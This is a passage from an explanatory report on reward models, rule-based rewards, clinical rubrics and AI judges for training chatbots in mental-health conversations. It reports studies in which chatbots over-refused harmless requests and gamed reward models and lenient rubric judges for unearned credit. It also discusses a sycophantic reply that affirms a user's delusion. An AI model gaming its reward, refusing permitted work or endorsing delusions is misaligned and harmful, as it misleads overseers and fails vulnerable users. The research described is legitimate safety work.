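The leading models also did worse on harms that build up over time. In paired comparisons, six of them averaged 85.8% on misbehavior by the therapist, such as judging the client, but 79.4% on bad effects of the treatment, such as a loss of hope. Agreeing with someone about aircraft for an hour is closer to the second kind of harm.

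Larger reward models didn't always judge better, either. In Skywork AI's *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, which did well on general benchmarks, one model with 8 billion parameters averaged 59.3%, while one with 0.6 billion averaged 62.1%.

None of these three studies tests delusions separately. The two on counseling found that reward models were weak on unfamiliar material, though usually better than chance. The 2022 result shows that they can do worse than chance when the right reply is the less obliging one, as it is in the aircraft conversation.

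### OpenAI's experiment with a helpful-only reward model

An OpenAI experiment with written rules began with reward data that had this kind of gap. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) described a method OpenAI developed partly because human safety labels were slow to collect and hard to correct. In one project, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such a problem often meant collecting the labels again.

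The researchers started with a "helpful-only" reward model. Annotators had ranked its training replies purely by helpfulness, and the data contained no conversations in which a user asked for potentially unsafe content. This is roughly what a developer would have after discarding every such conversation with a perfect filter.

Mu and colleagues tested this reward model on requests that a chatbot should refuse, such as requests for malicious code. For each request they generated an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals (for example, ones that scolded the user) and a reply containing the forbidden material. The reward model's scores did not separate the three kinds of reply. Training on those scores alone would not have consistently encouraged the chatbot to refuse.

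The result shows a blind spot, but not how much of it came from the missing conversations. Measuring that would require training the same reward model again with the unsafe requests included and labeled only for helpfulness.

### From a policy to a reward

To supply the missing judgment, the researchers began with a written policy. It covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigned each request one of three kinds of reply:

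- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot help, for requests such as instructions for a crime.
- **Soft refusal:** an empathetic reply that acknowledges the user's emotional state and encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods of self-harm.
- **Comply:** a full answer, including for harmless requests that merely mention a dangerous topic, such as a factual statement about suicide rates.

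The last category protects people like the novelist and the nurse from a filter's false alarms.

The researchers then broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, which they called propositions, about whether a reply, for example, contains a short apology, criticizes the user's values, or gently encourages the user to seek help. They had found that language models were more accurate at judging narrow statements like these than at rating a whole reply against a long policy.

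A grader language model checks each proposition. Its prompt contains a description of the policy, a few worked examples, and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no". The method uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes", so a doubtful case might receive 0.6 instead of a yes or no.

Some propositions matter mainly in combination. An ideal hard refusal apologizes, declines and does not judge the user. If the grader gives these conditions probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, their product is 0.84. The researchers calculated such a product for each of five classes of reply, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and rescaled the five products to add up to one. They call both the class probabilities and the individual proposition probabilities features. Each kind of reply, such as a hard refusal, had 18 to 23 features.

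The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the ordinary reward model's score:

total reward = reward-model score + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

A positive weight rewards a feature and a negative weight penalizes it. The reward model still scores relevance, clarity and general quality, which would be hard to capture in rules.

To choose the weights, the researchers generated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. They knew from the policy which reply should rank above which. They then adjusted the weights to reduce a penalty called the hinge loss, which for each pair is:

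hinge loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

The hinge loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. If the lead is smaller, or the worse reply is ahead, the loss grows with the shortfall. The Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models, by contrast, keeps shrinking as the lead widens but never reaches zero. Making the rules stronger therefore doesn't reduce the hinge loss any further once the better reply has a one-point lead. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes this as a design aim, so that the rules enforce the safety ranking while the reward model can still influence matters such as writing style.

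Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts for each kind of reply were enough to keep ranking errors low.

### Scoring the two aircraft replies

The same formula can be applied to the aircraft conversation with invented numbers. Suppose a reward model with a blind spot for delusions gives the agreeing reply, A, a score of 2.0 and the grounded reply, B, a score of 1.4. The developer writes three propositions and fits a weight to each. The grader then returns these probabilities:

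| Proposition | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the belief about aircraft | −1.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Acknowledges the user's feelings | +0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Suggests help from another person | +0.6 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The totals are:

A: 2.0 − (1.5 × 0.90) + (0.5 × 0.90) + (0.6 × 0.10) = 1.16

B: 1.4 − (1.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.90) + (0.6 × 0.80) = 2.26

Reply B now leads by 1.10. The hinge loss for this pair was 1 + 2.0 − 1.4 = 1.6 before the rules and is now zero, because the lead exceeds one point.

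Both replies earn 0.45 for acknowledging the user's feelings, so this proposition does not affect the choice between them. It would count against a curt reply that only told the user they were wrong. The rules can therefore reward reply A's kindness while penalizing its agreement.

In the example, the rules move the comparison about 1.7 points in B's favor, so the method would fail if the reward model preferred A by two points. Developers therefore have to fit the weights to the particular reward model they plan to use.

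The grader may also misread the reply. Reply A says that the flights are too regular to be chance, which implicitly endorses the belief. If the grader gave the first proposition a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, A's total would be 2.36 and A would win. This is a real risk because Chi and colleagues' lay raters often overlooked this kind of endorsement.

Written rules can also fail by omission. None of the 21 propositions used by Mu and colleagues concerned agreement with a false belief, so their rules could not have directly penalized the flaw in reply A, although their method could accommodate such a proposition.

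### Safety and needless refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots, the largest of them similar in size to GPT-4. All started from helpful-only data, and the first received nothing more. For the second, experienced annotators rated four replies to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, and the researchers added these ratings to the reward data. The third used the rules. The researchers measured how many of each chatbot's replies contained no disallowed content, and how often it avoided over-refusal (refusing a harmless request).

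| Test | Helpful-only | Human-labeled | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, human evaluation | 93.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Over-refusals avoided, human evaluation | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Safe replies, automated evaluation | 87.0% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Over-refusals avoided, automated evaluation | 97.8% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
| Safe replies to unsafe requests from WildChat | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

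The human-labeled chatbot was the safest but refused about 15% of harmless requests. The rule-based one was slightly less safe but answered nearly all of them. In the human evaluation, the researchers' summary measure, which weights safety and avoided over-refusals equally, was 97.1 for the rule-based chatbot, 95.8 for the helpful-only one and 91.7 for the human-labeled one.

That summary makes the helpful-only chatbot look better than it was, because four-fifths of the prompts in the human evaluation were harmless, and chatbots seldom produce forbidden material in reply to harmless requests. On unsafe requests that the researchers selected from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, almost a third of the helpful-only chatbot's replies were unsafe. A developer mainly concerned about dangerous replies might reasonably still prefer the human-labeled chatbot.

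The rule-based chatbot needed far less human labeling than the one trained on human ratings. The researchers labeled 518 replies by hand, marking which propositions were true of each, and used these labels to refine the grader's instructions. The chatbot trained on human ratings used roughly 6,000 prompts with four rated replies each. A version trained on only 518 of those replies did worse than the rule-based chatbot. The rules had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rule-based chatbot scored 74.4% and the helpful-only one scored 75.9%.

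The saving depends on a capable grader. On the hand-labeled replies, the largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the next largest and 43.8% for the smallest. Weaker graders mainly led the chatbot to refuse too often.

### How one percent of the data changed everything

The human-labeled chatbot in the table was a second attempt, made after the first refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the first chatbot's reward data, but they were unbalanced. Good refusals of dangerous requests outnumbered bad refusals of harmless requests by three to one, because annotators' low-ranked replies rarely included needless refusals. The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed the data by adding refusals as low-ranked replies to harmless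 prompts.

A small group of conversations can have a disproportionate effect on a chatbot's behavior. If the new labels always favor the more cautious reply, the reward model may learn that caution is better everywhere. The chatbot might then tell a user who complains about an unfair boss to see a therapist. To prevent this, the relabeled data needs cases where the cautious reply is worse.

Rules applied during training avoid this problem because no reward model has to infer them from examples. If the chatbot refuses a harmless request, the grader detects the refusal and immediately lowers the reward. Mu and colleagues also found that adding rules to a reward model trained on the human labels reduced its excessive caution. With a medium-sized chatbot, the share of harmless requests that were not refused rose from about 75% to 92%.

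### Self-harm was the weak point

The experiment went less well on the messages most relevant to sensitive conversations, in which people expressed a wish to harm themselves or asked how to do so. With the default settings, the chatbot's replies to these messages were poor in style. The training prompts included only about a quarter as many of these messages as harmless requests. When the researchers made the two roughly equal by adding more of these messages, the style improved and other safety measures did not get worse.

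The rules had been available throughout, but the chatbot had little practice, since a rule can reward a good reply only when a suitable message prompts the chatbot to write one. Written rules can replace a missing judgment but not the missing messages, which is a reason to keep the conversations regardless of the reward model's accuracy.

The evidence on self-harm is also more limited than the headline results suggest. According to the evaluators' own labels, the human evaluation included 283 harmless requests, 70 that called for a hard refusal, and none that called for a soft one. The automated evaluation included 185 self-harm prompts, but it relied on the same propositions as the training reward, so errors in the grader could have affected both. The largest grader was 98% accurate at recognizing an apology that acknowledged the user's feelings and 88% accurate at recognizing gentle encouragement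 to seek help.

A developer cannot assume that the rules for soft refusals, which were written for requests about self-harm, will work for other kinds of distress, such as delusions. The rules discouraged the chatbot from listing resources, prescribing specific solutions or asking for more information. The reply to the aircraft message that OpenAI presented as desirable in 2025 gives a US crisis number, suggests grounding exercises and ends with a question, so it would have lost marks on all three counts under the 2024 rules. This is not a contradiction on OpenAI's part, because Mu and colleagues described their policy as a simplified example.

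### Gains that did not come from the rules

The helpful-only chatbot became safer during reinforcement learning even though its reward data contained no unsafe requests, which complicates the case for rules. The medium-sized version's share of safe replies rose from 71% to 85%, assuming that two column headings in the paper's detailed results were swapped, as the surrounding text suggests. Mu and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data encourages politeness and that politeness may be correlated with safety.

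A reward model can thus score some unfamiliar conversations usefully by applying patterns learned from other data, but it is doubtful that this would help the aircraft user. A polite chatbot may be less likely to write malware, but politeness could make it more reluctant to contradict someone.

The rule-based chatbot had also been fine-tuned to imitate ideal replies before reinforcement learning began, so further tests with the medium-sized chatbot measured the effects of the rules and this imitation stage separately. With the imitation stage but no rules in the reward, 89% of replies were safe, compared with 85% for the helpful-only chatbot and 94.5% for the full method. With the rules but no imitation stage, almost 96% were safe, but the chatbot answered only 89% of harmless requests, compared with 94% under the full method. The rules therefore improved safety more than the imitation stage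 did, while the imitation stage helped to limit needless refusals.

### Later versions of the method

OpenAI reports that it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5, it changed how the parts of the reward combine. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well the reply complies with a written safety policy and one for how helpful it is.

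Multiplication prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a zero on the other. With the additive formula, reply A could still win if the reward model scored it high enough. With multiplication, if A scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, its reward would be 0, while reply B, with 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, would receive 0.7. The helpfulness score also rewards support for the user's underlying well-being, so B can score well without doing what the user asked.

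In a controlled comparison with a chatbot trained to refuse, this approach produced safer replies when the user's intent was unclear and similarly safe ones when the request was plainly harmless or malicious. The test prompts came from real ChatGPT use and covered topics such as crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but Yuan and colleagues do not list delusion or distress. The aircraft user would benefit only if the safety policy counted agreement with a delusion as a violation.

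Other researchers have tried to reduce the work of writing and weighting rules. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules automatically, uses a language model to judge whether a reply satisfies each one, and adds the fraction satisfied to the reward model's score, so every rule counts equally. In sensitive conversations, rules extracted from users' own approval labels might include the rule that a good reply confirms the user's experience, which would bring back the old bias in written form.

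Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started with 100 rules but used only five to compare each pair of replies. They chose the rules on which the two replies differed most, giving extra weight to rules relevant to the prompt. In the aircraft example, this method would favor the propositions about affirming the belief and suggesting help, and leave out the one about acknowledging feelings, because both replies score 0.9 on it. The researchers use the scores on these five rules to label one reply as better, then train an ordinary reward model on the labels. In January 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard.

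This is relabeling in the literal sense, and it means the developer doesn't have to run a grader on every rule throughout training. But the reward model must again infer the rules from examples, a step Mu and colleagues deliberately avoided, and it may infer the wrong ones if the examples are unbalanced.

Newer chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and rules can apply to that text too. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds up four scores from an AI judge: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of malicious content, whether they are consistent with each other, and whether the answer is useful. A separate language model writes guidance for the judge on each prompt. The method improved safety and reduced over-refusal in models of widely different sizes. But it trains the chatbot to look for malicious intent, which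 the aircraft user doesn't have.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in a mental-health setting in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a counseling reward model on plenty of relevant examples, about 30,000 comparisons based on annotations by clinical psychologists. They then used the model to train a chatbot for 200 steps and measured progress with MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health support conversations.

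The reward model's scores kept rising, but the chatbot's benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The chatbot had learned habits that the reward model overvalued. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", and many asked several questions at once. This is called reward hacking, where the score improves but the quality it should measure does not.

Baldo and colleagues responded by adding written rules during training. Every five steps, a language model examined 32 recent replies, looked for suspicious habits in the ones the reward model had scored well, and could add one new penalty. An AI judge then checked every reply against the current list, and each penalty that applied reduced the reward by 0.5. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80.

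The researchers also tried to fix the reward model itself. They created about 15,000 new comparisons that marked the discovered habits as worse, added them to the original data and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, moving from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a chatbot against the new version, the chatbot's benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits it exploited were different from the earlier ones.

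Keeping sensitive conversations and labeling them well therefore does not guarantee that a reward model will stay reliable under prolonged training. Rules can correct the model as problems appear, but Baldo and colleagues' method can't produce a penalty until a habit shows up in several replies. Their penalties also apply to every counseling conversation, whereas a clinician who reads one conversation can specify what a good reply to that user should contain.

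## How do clinicians' judgments become training scores?

The clinician writes that kind of specification as a rubric, with points for each criterion. An AI judge marks which criteria a reply meets, and a formula converts the marks into a score that serves as the reward. OpenAI's rule-based rewards applied the same statements to every request of a given kind, whereas a rubric can include criteria that matter in only one conversation, such as whether the reply states that aircraft cannot insert thoughts into someone's mind.

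### Writing and scoring a rubric

The best-known collection of medical rubrics is HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message, and physicians wrote the criteria for judging the next reply. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used rubrics of this kind to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. The median summary had 12 criteria, and about 30% of criteria described content to avoid. About 85% were each specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a shared list. HealthBench sorts its conversations into seven themes, including emergencies and uncertainty, but none is devoted to mental health.

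Criteria need exact wording because the clinician will not be there to explain them to the judge. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, asks experts to write complete sentences that a judge can mark as met or not met, and gives them several AI-written answers to test each rubric on. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which covers hospital decisions, requires a negative criterion to describe the mistake itself, so that finding the mistake subtracts the points. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) bases penalties on severity, with −10 to −8 for potentially life-threatening errors and −7 to −4 for significant failures of diagnosis or communication.

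A clinician might write these five criteria for the aircraft conversation:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the user is frightened | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| States that aircraft cannot put thoughts into anyone's mind | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Suggests contacting a doctor or a trusted person | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| Asks whether the user is safe at the moment | +5 | 0 | 0 |
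| Affirms the belief about aircraft or offers evidence for it | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **−5** | **+20** |

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out HealthBench's formula:

score = points from all criteria met, including negative ones / sum of the positive points available

The positive points in this rubric add up to 25. Reply B scores 20/25, or 0.80, losing points only for not asking about the user's safety. Reply A scores −5/25, or −0.20, which is raised to 0, as any negative score is.

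Scores depend heavily on how many points each criterion carries. Suppose a third reply comforts the user, asks about safety and suggests a doctor, but also agrees about the aircraft. It would earn 17 points, lose 10 and score 0.28. A blunt reply that only corrected the belief would score 0.32. A clinician might think agreeing with a delusion should lose a reply far more points, but a single HealthBench criterion can deduct at most 10.

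A rubric can get around the limit by counting the same failure twice. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user asks about a hemophilia patient who will not stop bleeding. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help and subtracts 10 for failing to do so. A reply that recommended fluids but never mentioned calling for help earned 7 points and lost 10, scoring −3 out of a possible 25.

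Raising negative scores to 0 also discards information. Reply A and an empty reply would both score 0, so training could not favor either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a formula that gives credit for each mistake a reply avoids and divides by the total of all points, ignoring minus signs. Under it, reply A would score 5/35, or 0.14, an empty reply 0.29 and reply B 0.86.

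### From rubric scores to a trained chatbot

HealthBench was built for testing, but rubric scores can also be used as a training reward, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2025). A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and an AI judge scored them. Training then made a reply more likely if it scored well relative to the other 15.

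Few expert-written rubrics existed, so a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation") so that they didn't need negative points.

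In one version, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and rated the reply from 1 to 10. It did somewhat better than the first and needed no weight tuning, but a single rating does not show which criterion a reply failed. The second version improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms over training on a judge's ratings without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

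A further experiment compared AI-written rubrics with those of HealthBench's physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
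| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics matched the physicians' only when the language model could see a reference answer. A developer may therefore be able to ask clinicians for good answers and have a language model write the rubrics. Training the chatbot only to imitate experts' answers did worst, at 20.4%, so turning the answers into scores improved results considerably.

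These results are weaker because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and testing, so a chatbot that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would also have scored higher on the test. But models trained the same way on science prompts also improved on a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% in relative terms, and a lenient judge could not have produced that gain.

### TherapyGym and a clinical rating scale

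A HealthBench rubric covers one reply, but some faults, such as an hour of agreement about aircraft, span a whole conversation. Clinicians already have scales for rating whole therapy sessions. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) built a reward from one of these, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess therapists who practice cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). The scale covers 11 skills, such as setting an agenda, understanding the patient and assigning homework. Raters score each skill from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory.

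The researchers first checked whether clinicians could apply the scale consistently to chatbots. Seven language models played the therapist with a simulated patient, producing 116 conversations of ten messages each. Two CBT-trained practitioners, both coauthors of the paper, rated the conversations without knowing which model had played the therapist. Both rated the same fifth of the conversations, and the researchers used these shared ratings to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.52, ranging from 0.72 for pacing to 0.23 for guided discovery. An early study of the scale with human therapists had found similarly moderate reliability.

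Huang and colleagues left guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques out of the reward because the practitioners' agreement on these two skills was 0.35 or lower. If two clinicians cannot agree on which session shows more of a skill, a chatbot trained on their scores may learn mostly noise.

Excluding guided discovery and CBT techniques makes the reward more reliable but narrower. Guided discovery means helping patients explore a problem and draw their own conclusions. CBT techniques include questioning a belief and testing it against experience. A therapist might well want to use both with the aircraft user. The cutoff was also somewhat arbitrary, since a fifth of the conversations is only about 23. Interpersonal effectiveness, which covers warmth and professionalism, stayed in the reward with an alpha of 0.37.

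The reward for a conversation was:

reward = sum of the nine remaining skill scores, each divided by 6 − 0.1 × number of safety violations

The four possible violations were giving medical advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a severe loss of everyday functioning. The penalty for each is small. Gaining one point on one skill adds 0.17 to the reward, which is more than the penalty for missing a crisis subtracts. The researchers tried larger penalties, but these often made the reward negative early on and destabilized training.

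The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters, using simulated patients drawn from 13,093 profiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 17,920 complete conversations. They estimate that the run cost about $700, most of it for the judge.

The practitioners rated 20 conversations from the original model and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average skill rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57. The average rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The share of conversations in which the chatbot failed to address a crisis fell from 50% to 20%, which is still far too high for a chatbot that talks to people in danger. A clinician from outside the project rated 20 of the sessions and also found a large gain, from 0.19 to 0.69.

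Huang and colleagues compared this training with cheaper alternatives, using the AI judge's average over all 11 skills:

| Method | Average skill score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.20 |
| Imitating transcripts of human therapists | 0.14 |
| Training on stored pairs of high- and low-scoring conversations | 0.31 |
| Rewriting the chatbot's instructions only | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning with the clinical reward | 0.61 |

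Training on the stored pairs used the same judge and about the same number of judged conversations as the reinforcement learning, but produced only about a quarter of the gain. This suggests that scoring new replies during training works better than relabeling a fixed set of old ones. Better instructions produced about two-thirds of the gain without any change to the model. The original instructions were only to act as a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise, so the chatbot's low starting score is probably due in part to the lack of detail in its instructions.

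The trained chatbot also improved on the two skills left out of the reward, according to the AI judge. Its score for guided discovery rose from 0.11 to 0.75. These gains are only tentative evidence that the exclusion did no harm, because the practitioners had agreed too poorly on guided discovery to provide a firm check on the judge's scores.

TherapyGym used only simulated patients, so its results do not show that anyone would feel better after talking to the chatbot. Its safety categories also do not cover agreeing with a delusion, so a chatbot that agreed with the aircraft user's theory could still earn points for its agenda, pacing and homework.

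### General criteria for emotional support

Some rewards for emotional support use neither a clinical scale nor a separate rubric for each conversation. In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated conversations based on 671 profiles from an online personality forum. An AI judge scored replies on general qualities such as emotional grounding and consistency with the user's personality. The researchers report gains in empathy, relevance and safety over other methods.

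These gains did not carry over well in a later test. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Kardia-R1 with the untrained model it started from on three empathy benchmarks. Kardia-R1 did better on one and worse on the other two, whichever of three AI judges did the scoring. On EQBench3, for example, Kardia-R1 scored 28.8 with one of the judges, while the untrained model scored 42.5 with the same judge.

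These researchers were promoting a rival method. They argue that a user may first need comfort, then understanding, then help with what to do next, so they trained a model to write a new rubric at every turn. In one comparison, they used these rubrics to replace an existing reward based on a simulated user's emotional reactions, and the chatbot's EQBench3 score rose from 44.2 to 55.9. This replacement is close to relabeling, since a simulated user's reaction resembles an approval label. But human annotators' preferences shaped the rubrics, and the benchmarks measured empathy, so a chatbot could score well while still endorsing a false belief.

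### Can an AI judge stand in for clinicians?

All these methods rely on a language model to apply the criteria, because no clinician could read 17,920 conversations for one training run. The scores reflect clinical judgment only to the extent that the model's marks match those of clinicians.

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between AI-played users and three general-purpose chatbots. Six licensed clinicians took part, with three rating each conversation. They judged whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. They rated the chatbot on each of these five points as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful, or not relevant.

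The clinicians agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77. Four AI judges using the same form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at alphas of 0.77 to 0.82. GPT-4o, the main judge, reached 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.87. An AI judge therefore agreed with the consensus about as well as individual clinicians agreed with one another. But a consensus is a steadier target than one person's opinion, and when the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more individual rater, the alpha was 0.76.

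The judges were less dependable on the most serious failures, identifying between 77% and 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus had marked as potentially very harmful. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians also varied with the chatbot it was judging, from 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself to 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, though each subgroup had only 30 conversations. The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, the company that makes VERA-MH.

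TherapyGym's judge, by contrast, raised many false alarms. It caught 21 of the 26 conversations in which the practitioners found the chatbot had failed to address a crisis, but also flagged 31 in which they found no such failure. Huang and colleagues consider this an acceptable tradeoff because a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. In training, though, each false alarm lowers the reward of an acceptable conversation, which could encourage the chatbot to bring up crisis where it does not belong. Across the nine rewarded skills and the two excluded ones, the judge's rankings had an average correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' ratings, compared with 0.58 between the two practitioners.

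*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found more serious problems in a benchmark the team released that October. The benchmark contains 1,000 requests for mental-health support, each with one human reply and nine AI replies. Three experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, giving 70,000 ratings per judge.

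The AI judges all scored empathy higher than the experts did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points. GPT-4o gave the highest scores, averaging 4.78 compared with the experts' 3.96. The researchers used an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency, to measure whether judges and experts ranked the chatbots in the same order. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance and informativeness, but only 0.26 to 0.69 for safety.

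A judge that scores replies too high can harm training if it inflates some scores more than others, or if it rates nearly every reply close to 5, which leaves little room to reward a better one. Adding 0.8 to every score need not harm training, because the differences between replies stay the same.

The low figures for safety also need careful interpretation, because the experts' average safety ratings for the nine chatbots all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, and small errors could change the order. The high figures for guidance are based on each chatbot's average over many conversations. Reinforcement learning needs a judge that can choose the better of two replies to the same message, and a judge that ranks the nine chatbots correctly on average can still often choose the wrong one.

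The contrast with VERA-MH may come partly from the questions each study asked. VERA-MH's form had 30 specific items about a chatbot's behavior, while Badawi and colleagues asked for an overall impression of safety. Mu and colleagues also found that narrow statements were easier for a language model to judge than a whole reply. But the VERA-MH and Badawi studies used different conversations, judges and statistics too, so comparing them cannot show how much the form helped.

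Neither study covers the aircraft conversation well. If the user showed no sign of suicidal thinking, every part of a reply would be marked "not relevant" under the VERA-MH rubric. Badawi and colleagues used single exchanges, so their benchmark has no conversations in which agreement gradually deepens over an hour. To test an AI judge on conversations like the aircraft one, a developer would need clinicians' ratings of such conversations. HealthBench provides a model for this test. It includes 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 replies, which anyone can compare with an AI judge's grades.

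### How a chatbot can satisfy a rubric without improving

Even a judge that passes such a check is open to reward hacking, which undid some of the counseling chatbot's progress in Baldo and colleagues' experiment. At Scale AI, Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom had co-written *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured reward hacking for rubrics.

They trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on medical prompts with rubrics. In one run the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and in another it was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked the marks but did not influence training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

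Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the chatbot's newly gained credits all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this share of false credit rose from 39% to 65% during training. Before training, only about 10% of all GPT-4o-mini's marks were credits that a majority of the panel rejected, so the gains from training were concentrated where the judge was wrong. With the stronger judge, the share of false credit stayed between 15% and 21%. The same pattern appeared on science prompts, and larger chatbots with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini just as much on medical prompts.

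With the weaker judge, the chatbot's HealthBench score peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. The score improved until the end of training with the stronger judge.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit into three groups. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a reply that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply had only implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. A criterion such as "acknowledges the fear and suggests a doctor or friend" would be prone to the first kind of error, so a clinician would do better to split it in two.

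Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, studied an extreme case they call vacuous credit, in which the judge rewards an action or piece of information that is entirely missing from the reply. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The reply only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. In the aircraft conversation, a judge might similarly give "your safety matters to me" the points for asking whether the user is safe.

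To find out how often this happens, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 replies that had received credit for a particular criterion. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion and keep the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only the general statements, the two judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. Removing the substance therefore reduced how often the judges gave credit, but much less than it should have. If GPT-5.5 left some of the substance in, the judges are better than these results suggest.

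Even if the judge is perfectly accurate, the rubric may leave things out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the chatbot trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

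A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' points rewarded a reply for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The chatbot's replies grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and the panel that preferred the original model consisted of language models, and no clinicians confirmed its preference. But the imbalance is easy to reproduce by accident, because a clinician can list what a frightened user needs to hear much more easily than every way a reply might encourage a delusion.

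### Which remedies help

Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it cut the number of false credits to about a seventh and roughly halved the loss of overall quality on medical prompts.

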